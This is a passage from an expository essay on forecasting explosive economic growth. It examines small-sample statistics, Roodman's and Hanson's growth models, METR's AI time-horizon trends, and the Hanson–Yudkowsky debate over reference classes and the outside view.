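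In *Low-Frequency Econometrics*, Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson (2015) work out how this scarcity affects long-range forecasts. They use 272 quarterly figures each for American growth per person and inflation, from 1947 to 2014. They summarise each series by its average and 12 weighted averages, whose weights rise and fall in waves of different lengths. The slowest wave completes half a cycle over the whole period, and the fastest completes six, or one about every 11 years. Each weighted average measures how strongly the series swings at that speed. The method ignores faster movements because a good or bad quarter reveals little about average growth over the next half-century. This reduces the 272 observations in each series to 13 numbers, which effectively makes forecasting a "small-sample" problem, as Müller and Watson put it.

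In the simplest case, growth varies around an average that never changes. The forecast interval for average growth over the next h years is then

m ± t·s·√(1/T + 1/h)

where m is average growth over T years of past data and s measures how widely growth swings over long periods. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use when they must estimate the spread from a small sample. The term 1/T reflects uncertainty about the true average, and 1/h reflects the luck of the coming years.

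Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, apply the formula as a forecaster in 1946 would have, using American data from 1901 onwards. Growth per person had averaged 1.86% a year, with very large swings. The 67% interval for average growth over the next 46 years runs from 0.1% to 3.7% a year, or anything from near-stagnation to a fivefold rise in income. Growth turned out to be 2.1%, near the middle. The much smaller swings of the period after 1946 would have narrowed the interval to between 1.3% and 2.4%, but nobody in 1946 could have known that growth would become so much steadier.

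The average may also drift, and it is hard to judge the size of that drift from 12 numbers. Müller and Watson therefore calculate two kinds of interval. The first averages over a range of assumptions about drift, and the second is wide enough to be reliable under every pattern of drift they consider. For American growth per person over 75 years, using data from 1947 to 2014, the first 90% interval is 0.9% to 2.7% a year and the second is −0.9% to 3.2%. After 75 years, income per person would be about half its starting level at the bottom of the wider range and about eleven times that level at the top.

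Long-range forecast intervals are hard to construct and to check because history contains few independent long periods. To judge forecasts up to 50 years ahead, Lunsford and West (2023) assembled about a century of growth, inflation and interest-rate data for each of several countries. A century contains only two separate 50-year periods, and the countries' records are not fully independent because wars and depressions struck many of them together.

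Müller and Watson got around the shortage of long-run data by testing forecasts on a shorter timescale. They used 260 days of financial data to forecast the average over the next 130 days, and repeated this across decades of records. For interest rates on short-term US government debt, 90% intervals that assumed a fixed average contained the outcome only 24% of the time. Wider, more cautious intervals contained it 85% of the time. An interval can therefore look precise simply because it assumes stability that doesn't exist.

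No interval of this kind comes near 30% growth, but that is weak evidence against explosive growth. The method allows for breaks like those of the past, and Müller and Watson acknowledge that a large enough break after the end of the data can make any prediction wrong.

### Forecasting from three transitions

The effective sample size shrinks further when the question is about transitions between eras. If the emergence of toolmaking counts alongside farming and industry, there have been three. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the size of the next one, meaning the factor by which it multiplies the growth rate. Suppose also that the three past sizes vary by a factor of 3, in the sense that their standard deviation on a log scale equals the logarithm of 3. (The figure is invented, but the calculation has the same form as Müller and Watson's.)

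With n past transitions, a 95% prediction interval runs from the typical size divided by 3^k to the typical size multiplied by 3^k, where

k = t·√(1 + 1/n)

For three transitions, t is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so k is 4.97 and the interval extends by a factor of about 235 in either direction. With very many transitions, k falls to 1.96 and the factor falls to about 9.

| Past transitions | t | k | Factor either way |
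|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 15.56 | about 27 million |
| 3 | 4.30 | 4.97 | 235 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.04 | 28 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.37 | 14 |
| Very many | 1.96 | 1.96 | 9 |

If a typical transition multiplied the growth rate by 30 (another invented figure), an economy now growing at 3% a year could end up growing at anywhere from 0.4%, a slowdown, to more than 20,000%. This interval is calculated as if the next transition comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so it leaves out any doubt about whether the past is relevant at all.

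Most of the interval's width comes from not knowing how much transitions vary. Three cases may resemble one another by luck, and the large value of t allows for that. If the forecaster knew that the true spread was a factor of 3, three cases would give an interval of only a factor of 12 either way. Reliable outside knowledge of how large such changes can be would therefore narrow the interval more than a fourth or fifth transition would.

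The 95% interval also makes the three cases look less informative than they are. An interval with a 50% chance of containing the next size extends a factor of only 2.8 either way, compared with 2.1 if we had data on very many transitions. From three cases, we can estimate the middle of the range fairly well but learn almost nothing about its extremes. That fits the critics' weak conclusion, that the record can't support confident estimates of magnitude, better than their strong one, that it contains no information.

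### A secure conclusion from poor data

Some conclusions hold even if the historical data are poor. For example, modern growth rates can't have lasted long before 1800, because earlier incomes would then have been below the minimum people can live on for long. This argument goes back to the economist Lant Pritchett.

Suppose income per person had been growing at 2% a year up to 1500, when Maddison puts it at $566. Going backwards in time, income falls by about 2% a year and reaches the $400 floor after

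ln(566/400)/ln(1.02) ≈ 18 years

So growth at the modern rate could have started no earlier than about 1482. Before that, people would have been too poor to survive.

This result barely depends on the accuracy of the figures. If the true floor was $200, the limit rises from 18 years to 53. If income in 1500 was also twice Maddison's estimate, it rises to 88. Each factor of two adds only 35 years, because the limit depends on the logarithm of these figures, and 35 years is trivial compared with twelve millennia. Sustained growth is therefore still ruled out, though short bursts followed by collapse are possible.

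A similar argument limits how fast population can have grown. Four million people increasing by 1% a year would pass today's 8 billion in less than 800 years, so even that rate can't have been normal since 10,000 BCE. Together, the two limits show that output growth of around 3% a year is recent, regardless of errors in the atlases.

The argument works because past income had to lie between a known later income and a floor it couldn't fall below. Within those limits, growth could have crept upwards for thousands of years or jumped around 1800, so the argument can't settle the dispute between Garfinkel and his critics. A forecaster also knows where the economy stands today, but has no equally useful limit on how large it can become. Roodman mentions one candidate, the flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior, which effectively caps what an economy on Earth can produce. This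 rules out infinite output, but sunlight brings the Earth thousands of times as much energy as people now use, so the cap is too high to show whether growth in 2080 will be 2% or 30%.

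## Rival curves that fit the same past

When several models fit the same data but disagree about cases that nobody has observed, philosophers of science say that the data underdetermine the choice between them. Underdetermination matters little for forecasting if all the models that fit the data make similar forecasts. The critics' second premise therefore depends on how many curves come close to the historical record and how far apart those curves are later this century.

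### An accelerating trend with random shocks

With its terms for depreciation (δ) and random shocks (ε), Roodman's growth equation is, in informal notation,

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + ε

In Roodman's model, a shock has lasting effects because it changes output, and output determines later growth. The economy continues from its new level rather than returning to a fixed path. Many older studies instead drew one smooth curve through the data and treated every departure from it as error, as if the world returned to the curve after each plague or invention.

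To fit the model, Roodman works with 1/y^B, which is proportional to 1/g. In the earlier derivation, 1/g fell by the same amount every year until it reached zero. With shocks it falls unevenly, following a process that financial economists had already studied, and a known formula gives the probability of each later value given an earlier one. So for any choice of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks, he can calculate how probable each GWP figure was, given the one before. He then searches for the values of these four parameters that make the whole series of 36 figures most probable.

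Roodman's preferred fit puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinity by 2047. The standard error of that median is about 8 years, so Roodman's essay gives a range of ±16 years. In the model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. No claim about the economy warrants that much confidence, and the figure assumes that the equation is correct. Roodman notes that his simulations allow for random shocks and for errors in the four fitted numbers, but not for uncertainty about the model's structure.

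### What moves the date

The paper dates from 2020 and its data end in 2019, although it went onto a preprint server only in May 2026. Roodman fits the same equation to several other series. The dates below are medians, and each projection starts from the last observation in its series.

| Data | B | Infinite by |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
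| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred GWP series, cut off at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's GWP series, cut off at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| Income per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 |

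The four GWP series that run to 2019 give dates between 2041 and 2073. That range is fairly narrow for such rough data, which counts against calling the date arbitrary once someone has accepted the equation and chosen output as the variable. When both series stop in 2000, using De Long's figures instead of the preferred series moves the date from 2031 to 2022. The effect of the latest data may be more telling, since extending the preferred series from 2000 to 2019 delays the projected singularity by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047.

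Switching the variable from output to population matters more, because it makes the projected date more than a century later, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman thinks this is because fertility fell so sharply in the twentieth century. He prefers output because societies reinvest part of it in whatever makes them productive, the process the equation describes.

The model fits income per person badly. If it starts from 10,000 BCE instead of 2019, half of its possible histories reach infinite income before 6600 BCE, and the French series gives much the same result. Incomes stayed near subsistence for thousands of years because population grew whenever food supplies did. A model with one variable can't reproduce that balance, so income in the model either takes off early or decays.

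The fit that starts in 1 million BCE has the opposite problem. It implies a 98% chance that an economy starting at that date would never take off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, since nobody would be around to fit growth curves in the histories where the economy withered. His other explanation is that the model is substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is.

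### How closely the curve follows the record

Roodman plots gross world product against the number of years before 2047, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on it. The graph is less impressive than it seems, because this scale gives the ten thousand years before 1 CE less room than the ninety years from 1947 to 2037. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) also calls the choice of end date in such graphs somewhat arbitrary. It adds a second graph of growth rates against output, which needs no end date and looks much noisier.

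Roodman's statistical checks are more informative. For each date, the model gives a range of possible outcomes based on the previous observation. If the model is right, the actual figures should be spread evenly across these ranges, landing in the bottom tenth about as often as in the top tenth. The position of one figure in its range should also be unrelated to the position of the next. Roodman's preferred fit passes the first test (p = 0.49), though he warns that the sample may be too small to reveal a failure. It fails the second (p = 0.007). The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 sit progressively higher in their ranges. From 1960 onwards, each figure sits lower in its range than the last, because growth has not accelerated as the model predicts.

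He also repeated the exercise using only the data from before each date. Output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the next two figures are above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 all fall at low percentiles. Growth was therefore more sudden than the curve predicted during the industrial revolution, and it has been slower than predicted in recent decades.

The formula for the years until a singularity, T = 1/(B·g0), shows how slow. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, a wait of 28 years from 2019 with B = 0.55 requires a growth rate of

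g0 = 1/(0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5%

Growth in Roodman's own series averaged 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2019. On the same path, growth would be above 8% in 2026, whereas the IMF expects 3.1%.

The gap opened gradually. The next table uses Roodman's fitted values of s and B to calculate the trend growth rate at each level of output, and compares it with actual growth in his series. All rates are instantaneous.

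| Decade from | Trend growth at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010 (to 2019) | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Four decades of shortfall in modern data are only weak evidence against the model, because its shocks are so large. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted values imply that growth in a single year has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, whereas actual annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −1% and 7.5%. With shocks of that size, a decade of 3.5% growth is only mildly unlikely when the trend is 6%. Roodman chose the formula for the shocks because it made the equations solvable. The formula ties the shocks to the same exponent B as the trend and makes them grow with the economy. He acknowledges that this inflexibility may lead the model to misjudge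 how random history is.

### A sequence of growth modes

In Hanson's model, growth is exponential most of the time and occasionally switches to a faster rate. Each long period of roughly steady growth is called a growth mode. A switch can happen without any change in the underlying rates. Suppose someone has £1,000 in an account that pays 1% a year and £1 in another that pays 10%. The total grows at about 1% for decades. After 81 years the second account overtakes the first, and soon the total grows at nearly 10%.

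Hanson fits models of this kind to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE. One version simply adds four exponential terms together. The version he prefers uses three terms and combines each new one, y, with what came before, x, by the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. He estimates a at 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry.

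| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The industrial mode has an odd start date because its transition is so slow. In this fit, the world economy was still doubling about every 15 years around 2000 because it was only partway to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

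Hanson assumes that the next mode will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than its predecessor and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. In the three-term version, each mode's doubling time was between about 150 and 240 times shorter than the previous mode's. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

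The narrowness of that range is misleading. Three modes have only two transitions between them, and Hanson gets a third speed-up by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as the mode before hunting. He admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. The four-term version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but its speed-ups vary much more, and it gives possible doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

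Applying the prediction formula from the earlier calculation about transitions to the speed-ups in the three-term version gives a 95% interval for the next doubling time of about half a week to seven weeks. For the four-term version, the interval runs from about three hours to 475 years. One author fitted both versions to the same data, and their average errors differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

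Hanson's dates vary too. If the industrial mode adds as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the three-term version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth instead gives 2072. Counting doublings of each term only while it dominates gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 post to an online mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected a faster mode within 50 years or so. In *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson 1998), published in a journal the same month, historical trends put such a change about a century and a half away.

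Hanson also tested both versions on data that ended in 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-term version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the industrial transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. So the version that fits the full record slightly better would have forecast the twentieth century worse. (The test is a little generous to both, since Hanson chose the equations knowing how the century turned out.)

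In the final version of his paper, Hanson (2000) says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts the projection as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

The modes model implies that a new mode should exist as a small, fast-growing sector long before it dominates, which analysts can check without waiting for world output to jump. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Computer hardware, doubling every year or two when he wrote, was his candidate for a similar sign of the next mode. But he says such fast processes almost always slow as they reach the limits of the wider economy, so most candidates will be false alarms.

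### Kremer's regression and the break around 1960

Kremer's 1993 study came before both models. He had no output series long enough, so he usually assumed that income stayed at subsistence level and used population in place of output. He took the average growth rate between each pair of dates and estimated how it depended on the population at the earlier date. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate of B, using data ending in 1960, was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another version of the regression gave 1.03.

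Roodman's estimate for population, using data up to 2019, is 0.56. Part of the gap between this and Kremer's estimate may come from how the two methods treat errors. Kremer's regression adds an independent error to each growth rate and doesn't model how a shock in one decade changes growth in the next. When Roodman simulated histories with a true B of 0.55, estimates by Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for his own. Even 0.14 is too small to explain a difference of almost half a point, so most of the gap probably comes from the data.

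World population grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1950s. With B = 1.22, the formula for T implies that population would become infinite about 44 years later, around 2000. Kremer made no such forecast, and Hanson lists Kremer's study among those that corrected for the recent slowdown. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

This suggests a third reading of the record, in which growth did accelerate but stopped accelerating around 1960. Once people in richer societies began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people, and the feedback between output, population and ideas weakened. In Roodman's series, output growth peaked in the 1960s at nearly 5% a year and has averaged between 3% and 4% in every decade since. A curve whose growth rate rises until 1960 and then stays flat fits this record and never reaches a singularity.

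The 1960 date applies only to world totals. Income per person in the leading economies had stopped accelerating long before, and world growth kept rising partly because poorer countries were catching up. The reading also needs an extra assumption, a break whose date its supporters chose after seeing the data. Slowdowns have also ended before. World output was lower in 1400 than in 1300, a decline that both accelerating curves and growth modes have to treat as an interruption. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether forecasters should follow the very long accelerating trend or the recent flat one. It adds that machines able to replace human labour might remove the limit that slow population growth imposes.

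### What the curves imply for this century

| Model | Main evidence | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, GWP | 36 figures since 10,000 BCE | Infinite output, median date 2047 |
| Roodman, population | World population since 10,000 BCE | Infinite population, median date 2175, so probably not this century |
| Hanson, three modes | 54 figures since 2 million BCE | A new mode around 2070, or already overdue, with output doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
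| Hanson, four terms | The same | A new mode in 2032, 2066 or after 2100, or already overdue, with output doubling every 2.6 weeks to 4 years |
| Hanson, accelerating curve for comparison | The same | Infinite output in 2004 |
| Kremer's regression, extended from 1960 | Population up to 1960 | Infinite population around 2000 |
| Acceleration ended around 1960 | Growth rates since 1960 | Steady or slowing growth, with no explosion |

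Two of these curves have already failed, at least as literal forecasts. The others imply doubling times for the economy ranging from a few weeks to decades. Even Hanson's accelerating curve and Roodman's, which use the same basic equation for GWP, reach infinity 43 years apart.

Cold Takes argues that the choice between smooth acceleration and growth modes matters less than it seems, because both extrapolations lead to a dramatic speed-up this century. This is right about those two models. Roodman makes a similar point in a comment on Garfinkel's review: if each new mode arrives sooner and grows faster, the sequence also ends in a singularity. But both models lead to a speed-up because they assume that the tendency to accelerate will continue. The historical curves can't rule out the reading in which that tendency ended in 1960.

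### Whether a formal test can choose between them

In the same comment, Roodman objects to how loosely people say that one curve fits history better than another. Anyone can write output as a curve plus an error. If the error can be anything, he says, "every model then fits", including one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the error covers whatever the curve gets wrong.

A formal model must include an assumption about how its errors behave, which makes it possible to detect a bad curve. Suppose an S-shaped curve levels off in 1950, but actual population keeps climbing. The errors after 1950 will all be positive, which is evidence against the model if it assumes that errors are independent.

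The argument is a good one, and Roodman's own model illustrates it. We can tell that nineteenth-century growth was too fast for his curve, and growth in recent decades too slow, only because he stated what the errors should look like. His method also rules out a rival model with a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE, which fits so much worse that we can reject it at any usual significance level.

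Growth modes are harder to judge this way. Hanson reports an average error of 10% for an accelerating curve and under 2% for either version of his growth-mode model. But a basic accelerating curve has three adjustable numbers, while each of his versions has eight, and more adjustable numbers nearly always bring a curve closer to the data. The improvement would still be far too large to dismiss if the 54 errors were independent, but they aren't, because Hanson traces the main errors to fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he puts significant weight on all of those episodes being in the past, but he hasn't seen a simple set of equations that would produce them.

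Past data also cannot distinguish between models that differ only at levels of output the world has not yet reached. For example, one could add a rule to Roodman's equation that growth stops accelerating once output passes $100 trillion, in the same 1990 dollars. Output in 2019 was still below that level, so the original and altered models assign the same probability to every figure in his series, and more or better data about the past would not change that. Yet the original model leads to a singularity, while the altered one leads to steady growth. A forecaster can prefer the original because it is simpler, or the altered version because of some known limit on growth, but either reason comes from outside the GWP record.

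### Why Davidson discounts the extrapolation

Davidson, who analysed Roodman's model for his own study of explosive growth, doesn't take its dates at face value. One reason, which requires no economic theory, is that the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, whereas leading economies have recently grown at about 2%. In the model, the growth rate doubles each time output rises by a factor of about 3.5, so it is natural to measure progress by counting these doublings. By that measure, 7% is almost halfway from 2% to 30%.

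In Roodman's model, with B = 0.55, the growth rate takes about 45 years to double from 2% to 4%, but only about 13 to double from 7% to 14%. When Davidson adjusted the model so that growth in 2020 was 2%, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to 2110 or later. Setting 2020 growth to 3.5%, the recent world average, gave about 2075. He doesn't claim that these adjustments improve the model, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. They do show that Roodman's date is early in large part because his model puts growth in 2020 higher than it actually was.

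He also observes that a forecaster who had relied on the curve in recent decades would have had to keep postponing the explosion. For example, the projected date moves from 2031 to 2047 when Roodman's data end in 2019 instead of 2000.

His most important reason is that the feedback behind past acceleration has stopped. Davidson thinks that growth accelerated largely because extra output produced extra people, until fertility began to fall in the late nineteenth century. Advanced AI might restore the feedback, because an economy could use its extra output to build more machines that do the work of people. Roodman's curve may be some guide to how quickly growth would rise after such machines arrived, but it can't show when they will arrive, because it assumes that the feedback is already running. Davidson still considers the model useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically.

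### A short series with three slopes

The same difficulty appears in much newer data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, where length is the time skilled people take to do the task. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table extends each rate for two years from an illustrative starting point of five-hour tasks.

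| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 66 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 240 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 295-fold | 1,470 hours |

At 40 hours a week, these tasks would take under two weeks, six weeks and about 37 weeks. The data don't show whether the trend has permanently steepened or the last two years were unusually fast, and the forecasts already differ by a factor of 22 two years ahead.

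METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) included a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A cut of that size lowers both the starting point and the slope of a forecast. If it applied in full to the newest model and not at all to one from two years earlier, the fastest forecast would start from four hours instead of five and grow 236-fold, reaching about 940 hours. That is a third less than before but still about 14 times the uncorrected forecast from the trend since 2019, so the choice of starting year matters far more than the correction. Results from new models should distinguish the three trends much sooner than new GWP figures will distinguish the growth curves, provided that METR can build tests with tasks hundreds of hours long.

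## Whether the past resembles an unprecedented technology

Even if historians had an accurate record of world output since 10,000 BCE, and one curve fitted it far better than any other, a forecaster who extended that curve to 2080 would be assuming that the process behind past growth will also produce future growth. The critics' third premise is that this assumption is unsafe for an unprecedented technology, because the processes that changed growth in the past may not resemble the one that changes it next.

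### The reference class problem

A forecaster who reasons from past cases has to decide which are similar enough to the one she is forecasting. These cases make up her reference class. Most events belong to several reference classes, which can lead to different forecasts. For example, a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons may live longer than the average smoker but not as long as the average marathon runner. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem.

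An insurer can ease the problem by finding records of more people who both smoke and run. But extra data help only if they come from the process being forecast. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives an example from the start-up of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor a little at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the number would keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have forecast another plateau, and a thousand more such readings would have made them more confident in that wrong forecast.

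Fermi knew better because he understood the mechanism. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, a single neutron leads to k more, then k², and so on, so the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

This comes to 10 neutrons when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Fermi's last pull raised k to only 1.0006. An observer who knew this theory could have predicted the threshold from the plateaus, because the reciprocal of their height is proportional to 1 − k and falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he doesn't expect equally exact forecasts about AI.

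### Hanson's outside view

Hanson opens his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity* with Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 distinction between inside and outside views. A forecaster taking the inside view starts from the details of the case at hand, including the plan, the obstacles and the ways events might unfold. With the outside view, the forecaster sets most of these details aside and starts from the statistics of similar cases.

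Good evidence supports the outside view for everyday tasks, and Yudkowsky describes some of it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one experiment, people who had to say when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only had to name a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline.

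Hanson put the next great change in growth in the same reference class as the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from these earlier changes that a new and much faster growth mode was perhaps already due.

He also used the class to predict who would gain. He thought early adopters had gained a smaller lead with each transition, partly because people had become better at sharing information, so a new idea could spread without its owners displacing their rivals. Economies had also come to depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He concluded that a single AI in somebody's basement was unlikely to take over the world. This forecast about the character of a change depends on a trend across three or four cases.

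In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same month, Hanson wrote that "we would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", but that ignoring them also seemed foolish. According to the published opening, he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson commented on his blog that this was a bit too bold, since his last draft had said only that such a break may come.

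Hanson departed from the outside view when he considered what could cause the next growth jump, because he relied on facts about the present economy that a list of past jumps does not contain. He reasoned that wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a technology that replaced human labour could speed up the whole economy. He argued that a breakthrough confined to manufacturing could not do this, because capital costs in manufacturing are too small a share of output.

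### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

Yudkowsky thought such comparisons relied on surface similarities. In *The Outside View's Domain*, he mocked them with a passage from Plato in which Socrates reasons that the living must come from the dead, since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the long exchange of blog posts that followed later in 2008. In it, Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for tasks like homework, where there are many past cases and planners are too optimistic. He also accepted that engineers can calculate an unprecedented result for a moon rocket or a computer chip, because they understand each part well enough. But he argued that neither method works when the underlying causes change. The best anyone can do then is take a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about the causes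 and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support is lopsided.

His main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Writing in 2008, he wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines much smarter than people, because the trend depends on engineers and on how fast they think. If better-designed minds did the work a million times faster, he would expect quicker progress, but he wouldn't say how much quicker or whether growth would still be exponential.

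This projection describes what would follow if such minds existed but gives no date for them. It also relies on past experience, because our evidence that thinking speed matters in engineering comes from human engineers. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't support the strong version of the third premise, that the next change shares nothing relevant with past ones.

The weak inside view also lacks a track record. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of a historical case in which a trend and a weak inside view had led to opposite predictions, so he couldn't say which is usually right. His clearest example of a break with all earlier trends was the first molecule to copy itself, but he didn't claim he would have foreseen birds or squirrels if he had been there. The example shows that extrapolation can fail badly, but not that reasoning about causes would have done better.

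Hanson gave an example of a promising causal story that had produced little. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky called the comparison with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", so the two again disagreed about which cases were similar.

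### Who decides what counts as similar

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface and deep features, arguing that things are similar for some purposes and not for others. A hammer may be like a mask to someone decorating a wall, if their colours and textures match, but that match is irrelevant to someone estimating the burden of carrying the hammer in a tool kit. He analysed machine minds using the categories of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades on other growing systems.

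Yudkowsky replied that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category comes close to assuming the conclusion, and he asked what justified the category. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know how the poison acts on muscles. Knowing how it acts could also help us predict its effect on a creature that nobody has ever poisoned. Hanson's categories are difficult to extend to self-improving AI because economists tested them on economies run by human brains.

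Hanson accepted that comparisons get harder as cases become more different, but he saw no sharp point at which they stop being useful. In a comment on Yudkowsky's later post, he described inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. He is right that usefulness declines gradually, but this means growth modes deserve only partial weight as a guide to AI, which is consistent with Hanson's own estimate. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability between a quarter and a half. So the main defender of this reference class already accepts the weak version of the third premise, that there is a real chance the next change works differently.

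Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* quotes him as saying that the number of possible classes is unlimited and everyone has a different one. The table shows four that people have applied to advanced AI. One comes from taw, a user of the online forum LessWrong, and Yudkowsky attributes another to the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

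| Reference class | Chosen by | Past cases | Suggestion for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in the growth rate | Hanson | Humans, farming, industry | Much faster growth across the whole economy |
| New ways of finding better designs | Yudkowsky | Origin of life, human intelligence | A break with all earlier trends |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | taw | Apocalyptic prophecies | Nothing much happens |
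| Technologies that follow Moore's law | Kurzweil | Computer chips | Exponential progress continues |

Yudkowsky points out that people could always name the right reference class afterwards. They can say that AI resembled farming if the whole economy speeds up, or the origin of life if one machine suddenly outstrips everything else.

He does suggest a way to judge a class in advance. Past cases support a confident forecast if the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another, as when the same student starts another essay. Hanson's growth modes differ a great deal. In his own fit, the switch to farming was much more abrupt than the switch to industry. AI might therefore differ from these modes no more than they differ from one another, but a class this varied supports only a vague forecast, like the enormous interval calculated earlier from three transitions.

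In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson says the transitions provide a "useful if weak data-driven prior", though he denies that a hidden law governs them. He notes that dozens of factors in growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the growth rate rose suddenly and stayed high only three times. With 60 such factors (an invented figure), a forecaster might give any new one a 1 in 20 chance of causing a lasting jump. That is a reasonable starting point, but her final estimate would depend mostly on whether she thought machines that could replace human labour were a typical new factor, and she couldn't determine that from the list of past factors.

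### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, even though they had plenty of data. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that the numbers in an economic model often depend on the policies in force when the data were produced, so they may change if the policy changes.

A simplified version of one of his examples shows how this happens. Suppose that firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes the general rise for extra demand for its own goods. If we measure output as a percentage above or below normal, then

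output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For thirty years, inflation averages 2%, with ups and downs that nobody can foresee, so firms always expect 2%. An economist who overlooks expectations compares output with inflation and finds that

output = 0.5 × inflation − 1

This equation fits all thirty years. It implies that raising inflation to 6% would lift output to 2% above normal, so the government adopts the plan. It works at first, but then firms come to expect 6% inflation and output returns to normal, because 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. The −1 in the economist's equation was minus half of expected inflation, so it becomes −3 under the new policy. With another century of data from the old policy, the economist could have estimated the −1 more precisely but still wouldn't have learned that it could change.

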